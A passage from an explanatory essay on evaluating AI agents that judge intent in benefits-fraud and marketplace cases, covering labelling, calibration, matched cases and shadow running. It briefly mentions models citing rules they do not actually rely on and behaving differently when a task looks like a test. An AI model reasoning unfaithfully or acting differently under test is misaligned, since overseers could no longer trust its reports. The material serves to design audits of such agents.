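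### Labelled cases and the source of the labels

Labelled cases can teach a model things that are hard to write into a policy, such as what a careless month typically looks like in a claimant's records. Developers give the model case files labelled with the correct finding and adjust the model until its answers match. Each file should include the surrounding context, as Wang and colleagues proposed for abusive posts.

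The model may also learn other patterns that tend to go with the labels. If past investigators mostly pursued people who wrote in broken English, the model could learn to treat broken English as a sign of fraud. It would then give the expected answer on similar files for the wrong reason, and could fail when the agency used it elsewhere.

Each case also needs a correct finding, and agencies seldom know for certain whether a claimant lied. One solution is to invent cases, so that the writer decides whether the claimant lied, but the evidence in them may be unrealistic. If the writer believes that liars give vague answers, the liars in the invented cases will give vague answers, and a model with the same bias will score well.

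Staged cases would be more realistic. An agency could pay volunteers to fill in its real form from made-up payslips, asking some to hide their overtime and the rest to answer as accurately as they can. The agency would know who had lied, and the others would make genuine mistakes. The volunteers who lied would still differ from real fraudsters, because they would be following instructions and have nothing to lose.

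Cases that officials or courts have already decided contain real evidence, but the labels may be wrong. After a review, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions withdrew 197 of the 839 penalties that claimants had accepted over two years. A developer who had collected the files before the review would probably have labelled all 839 as fraud. Wrong labels also distort the test. If officials are right 90% of the time, a model that is always right will agree with only 90% of their decisions, while a model that copies all their mistakes will score 100%. Decisions from contested hearings are probably better labels, though the people who reach a hearing are not typical.

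Labels can also come from what claimants do after a clear correction, which covers people whom nobody accused. But this behavior is only moderate evidence of intent. Banned claimants also send no more reports, so many of the cases that officials considered most serious would have no such label.

An agency could use invented cases to teach the model the categories, staged cases to test whether it can infer what someone knew, and contested decisions to check that it can handle real files. A person's later behaviour is too ambiguous to serve as a label alone, but it can show which labels should be rechecked. The agency should keep the test cases out of the training data and include "undetermined" as a label so the model doesn't learn that every file has an answer.

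### Rewarding the finding separately from the sanction

In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The grader can be a person or another model, and often works from a rubric, a list of what a good answer should contain.

A rubric that scores only the final outcome can reward a false accusation. Suppose the laundry worker made an honest mistake, so the right outcome is no ban. A model that wrote "She lied, but a ban would be too harsh" would get full marks. The model might also learn to adjust its finding to justify whichever sanction it chose.

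It would be better to train the model on two separate tasks. In the first, it reads the file and gives only a finding and the evidence for it. In the second, the trainer supplies the finding and the model chooses the measure the rules prescribe. An agency that leaves all sanctions to officials can skip the second task.

The model should give its finding as a probability, and the rubric should reward accurate probabilities. A common method is to set the penalty equal to the square of the error. If the model gives a probability *p* that the claimant lied, the penalty is (1 − *p*)² if she did and *p*² if she didn't. Suppose 70% of claimants with a certain kind of file lied. A model that gives 70% has an average penalty of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, while one that gives 100% has an average penalty of 0.30, so exaggerated confidence increases the penalty.

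The rubric should also score the model's reasons. *ContextAdapt* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2026) tested 12 models on professional dilemmas about honesty, autonomy and confidentiality, such as what a doctor should tell a patient. The models' recommended actions scored 95.9% against professional standards, but only 46.1% of the responses justified the action with the relevant professional rule. Most of the others appealed to a general principle or moral intuition.

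Reasons are hard to grade reliably. In one study that used three models as graders, any two of them agreed on the action in 91 to 95% of cases but on the type of reason in only 56 to 69%. A model could also learn to cite the right rule without relying on it. A developer can check for this by removing the cited evidence and running the file again. If the agent cites an altered payslip as its reason but reaches the same finding without it, the payslip was probably not the real reason.

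### Exceptions

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi also tested whether models correctly apply exceptions to rules. For example, a solicitor normally needs a client's instructions but may act without them in some emergencies. In one version of this case, the client is unconscious in hospital and a filing is due that day, so the exception applies. In another, the client has missed two calls and nothing is urgent, so it doesn't. A third version is close to the boundary of the exception.

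The models failed to apply a valid exception in 3.5% of the relevant responses and applied an invalid one in 1.3%. Both rates are low, but exceptions in enforcement are often excuses, so the more common error would hurt honest claimants. The study had only 24 exception cases, and no professional in the four fields checked them. The decisive fact is also plain in these cases, whereas in a real file it might appear once in a call log.

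An agency could write similar cases about wrong advice from its own staff. In the first, a call note shows that a caseworker told the laundry worker to enter her take-home pay, and the agent should report an agency error. In the second, she says that a colleague at the hotel told her to do it, and the agent should not report an agency error. In the third, the call note contains only "discussed earnings with claimant", and the agent should ask what the caseworker said.

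### Matched cases

Matched cases can show how much the agent's answer depends on a person's state of mind and how much it depends on the outcome. The marketplace could start with one seller who lists a recalled cot and write four versions of her file. In the two deliberate versions, the log shows that she opened the recall notice the day before she listed the cot. In the two versions with an honest mistake, the notice reached her the day after she listed it. In one version of each pair the cot injures a baby, and in the other the buyer returns it unused. Everything else stays the same, including the price, her sales record and her messages.

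The agent then recommends a measure on a scale from 0 to 4, where 0 means only taking down the listing, 1 an explanation, 2 a warning, 3 a temporary restriction and 4 a suspension. Suppose the average scores over many such sets are as follows.

| | Harm | No harm | Effect of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate | 3.6 | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| Mistake | 1.8 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Effect of intent | 1.8 | 2.6 | |

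The average effect of intent is (1.8 + 2.6) / 2 = 2.2 points, and the average effect of harm is (0.4 + 1.2) / 2 = 0.8. The agent therefore gives much more weight to intent than to harm on average, but harm raises the score three times as much for a mistake (1.2 points) as for a deliberate violation (0.4 points). A seller who made an honest mistake would come close to getting a warning because a baby happened to be harmed.

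Part of this difference could come from the scale, since a deliberate violation that already scores 3.2 has little room to rise. Even so, the 1.2-point increase for mistakes would not be justified. Very different decisions can also produce the same average. A score of 1.8 could mean that nearly every seller gets a warning, or that 45% are suspended and the rest only lose the listing. So the marketplace should also report how many honest sellers received each measure.

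It should ask for the probability of intent separately and compare that across the same four versions. The injury happened after the listing and is not evidence of whether she had read the notice, so it should not affect the finding of intent. Some people think harm should affect punishment, and under the law it often does, but that is a separate question. If harm raises the agent's probability of intent, the agent is making the same mistake as the people who called an employer's 3% risk of injury intentional.

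The test should also present the seller's state of mind in two ways. In one version, the file includes the statement "the seller knew", so the test measures only whether the agent gives knowledge the right weight. In the other, the file contains only the log, and the agent also has to work out that she knew. An agent that passes the first version but fails the second needs help interpreting evidence, and a better policy on sanctions won't correct that problem.

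Sauter and Schirmer (2026) used a similar design with 22 models in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*. They made small changes to 302 moral dilemmas, such as turning strangers into the decision-maker's family. Most changes made the models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to choose an action that broke a moral rule. The researchers also surveyed 132 people about 20 of the dilemmas. Most of the models were influenced most by spelling out the benefits of breaking the rule, while people were influenced most by family ties. A model that agreed with people about the original dilemmas did not necessarily change its answers in the same way people did.

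An agency therefore can't assume that a model that agrees with caseworkers on ordinary files also responds properly to intent and harm. Sauter and Schirmer asked models what they would do themselves, so their figures don't show how a model judges somebody else. Their method is still worth copying because they asked each question in three forms and with the two options in either order, ten times each, to keep quirks of wording from deciding the result.

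Averages can also hide how a model's answers change with the stakes. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi made the consequences of some cases more or less serious without changing which rule applied. Llama 3.1 70B, an older open model, was appropriately honest with patients in every high-stakes answer but scored 8.8% when little was at stake. On medical confidentiality, Gemma 3 27B scored 92.5% at low stakes and 30% at high stakes. Serious consequences made both models more likely to disclose information, which was right in the first case and wrong in the second. An enforcement agent might similarly become more suspicious as the sum of money grows, and a test with only $65 overpayments would miss this.

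### Changes that should make no difference

The agency should also rewrite the claimants' messages in different dialects and with common grammatical errors. People who speak those dialects should write the new versions, and a caseworker should check that the facts are the same. "I work extra shift" could describe one night in March or a regular arrangement, so it is not a fair substitute for "I worked an extra shift".

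Some findings will change by chance, and the agency can measure how many by running the original files twice. Suppose 80 of 1,000 findings change between those two runs, and 80 also change when the agency puts the messages into dialect. If 70 of the findings that changed with dialect became harsher and only 10 became milder, the agent is treating dialect more harshly even though the totals match, since chance alone would produce about 40 of each.

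A calibration check compares the agent's probabilities with what turns out to be true. Suppose the agent gives each of 200 claimants a probability of about 90% of having lied, and full investigations find that 140 of them (70%) did. An agency relying on the agent's figure would expect to punish 20 honest people if it sanctioned all 200, but it would punish 60. The agency could treat the agent's "90%" as 70% from then on and require more evidence before a sanction.

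That correction could still be unfair to some groups. Suppose that, among those claimants, 85 of the 100 fluent writers had lied but only 55 of the 100 who wrote in a second language had. The correct figures would then be 85% for the first group and 55% for the second. The agency should look for the cause, such as the weight the agent gives to short answers, and fix it. The agency also has to check calibration on a random sample of real cases, because the matched test has an artificial base rate of 50%.

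### Checks on real cases

Before giving the agent any power, the agency can run it in the background for a few months, which engineers call shadow running. Officials decide cases as usual without seeing the agent's findings. Another person then reviews the cases where the agent and the officials disagree, along with some where they agree, since both may have made the same mistake.

The agency should disconnect the agent's tools during this period so that it can't send letters or stop payments. Mowshowitz reports that, under OpenAI's current Spec, models should treat the side effects of their actions as real even when a task looks like a test. If a model follows that instruction, its behaviour in the trial should be a better guide to its behaviour afterwards. But shadow running can't show whether officials will defer to the agent once they see its opinions. To find out, the agency could next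 show the opinions to a randomly chosen half of its caseworkers and compare their decisions with those of the other half.

Once the agent is in use, the agency needs reviewers to decide a random sample of closed cases again without knowing the first result. Sanctions are rare but serious, so the agency should sample them more heavily. Suppose it closes 10,000 cases and imposes 200 sanctions. Reviewers examine 100 of the sanctions and find 10 wrong, which suggests about 20 wrong sanctions in total. They also examine 490 of the other 9,800 cases and find 5 wrong, which suggests about 100. The estimated error rate is therefore 120 in 10,000, or 1.2%. Dividing the 15 errors by the 590 reviewed cases would give 2.5%, which is too high because the sample contains so many sanctions. The estimate of 100 is rough because it is based on only 5 errors, and the true number could plausibly be anywhere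 from about 30 to 230.

The agency should repeat the matched cases and the calibration check whenever the developer updates the model or the agency changes the policy. A new model may be better on average but worse at recognising a particular excuse.

People will also learn which explanations are accepted. Suppose that in January, 400 claimants explain a low figure by saying they entered their take-home pay, and this fits the records of 360 of them. In June, 900 claimants give the same explanation, and it fits the records of 450. The worrying change is that the number whose records don't fit rose from 40 to 450. The rise in the total could be innocent, for example if an advice charity had told its clients to explain how they worked out their figure. The agency should check the explanation against the records each time, and not hold other people's misuse of it against the 450 whose records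 fit.

Retraining can make an agent more likely to accept well-written excuses. If the agent accepts one and the agency later uses that case as a training example of an honest mistake, the next version will learn to trust the same wording. Developers should leave cases out of the training data when the only evidence of honesty was the claimant's own account. They can also test the agent by polishing the wording of an excuse without adding facts, then checking that the finding stays the same.

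A well-informed liar could report exactly her take-home pay every month so that her records look like those of someone who misread the form. The agent couldn't tell the difference at first, but her excuse would be much weaker if she did it again after a clear correction.
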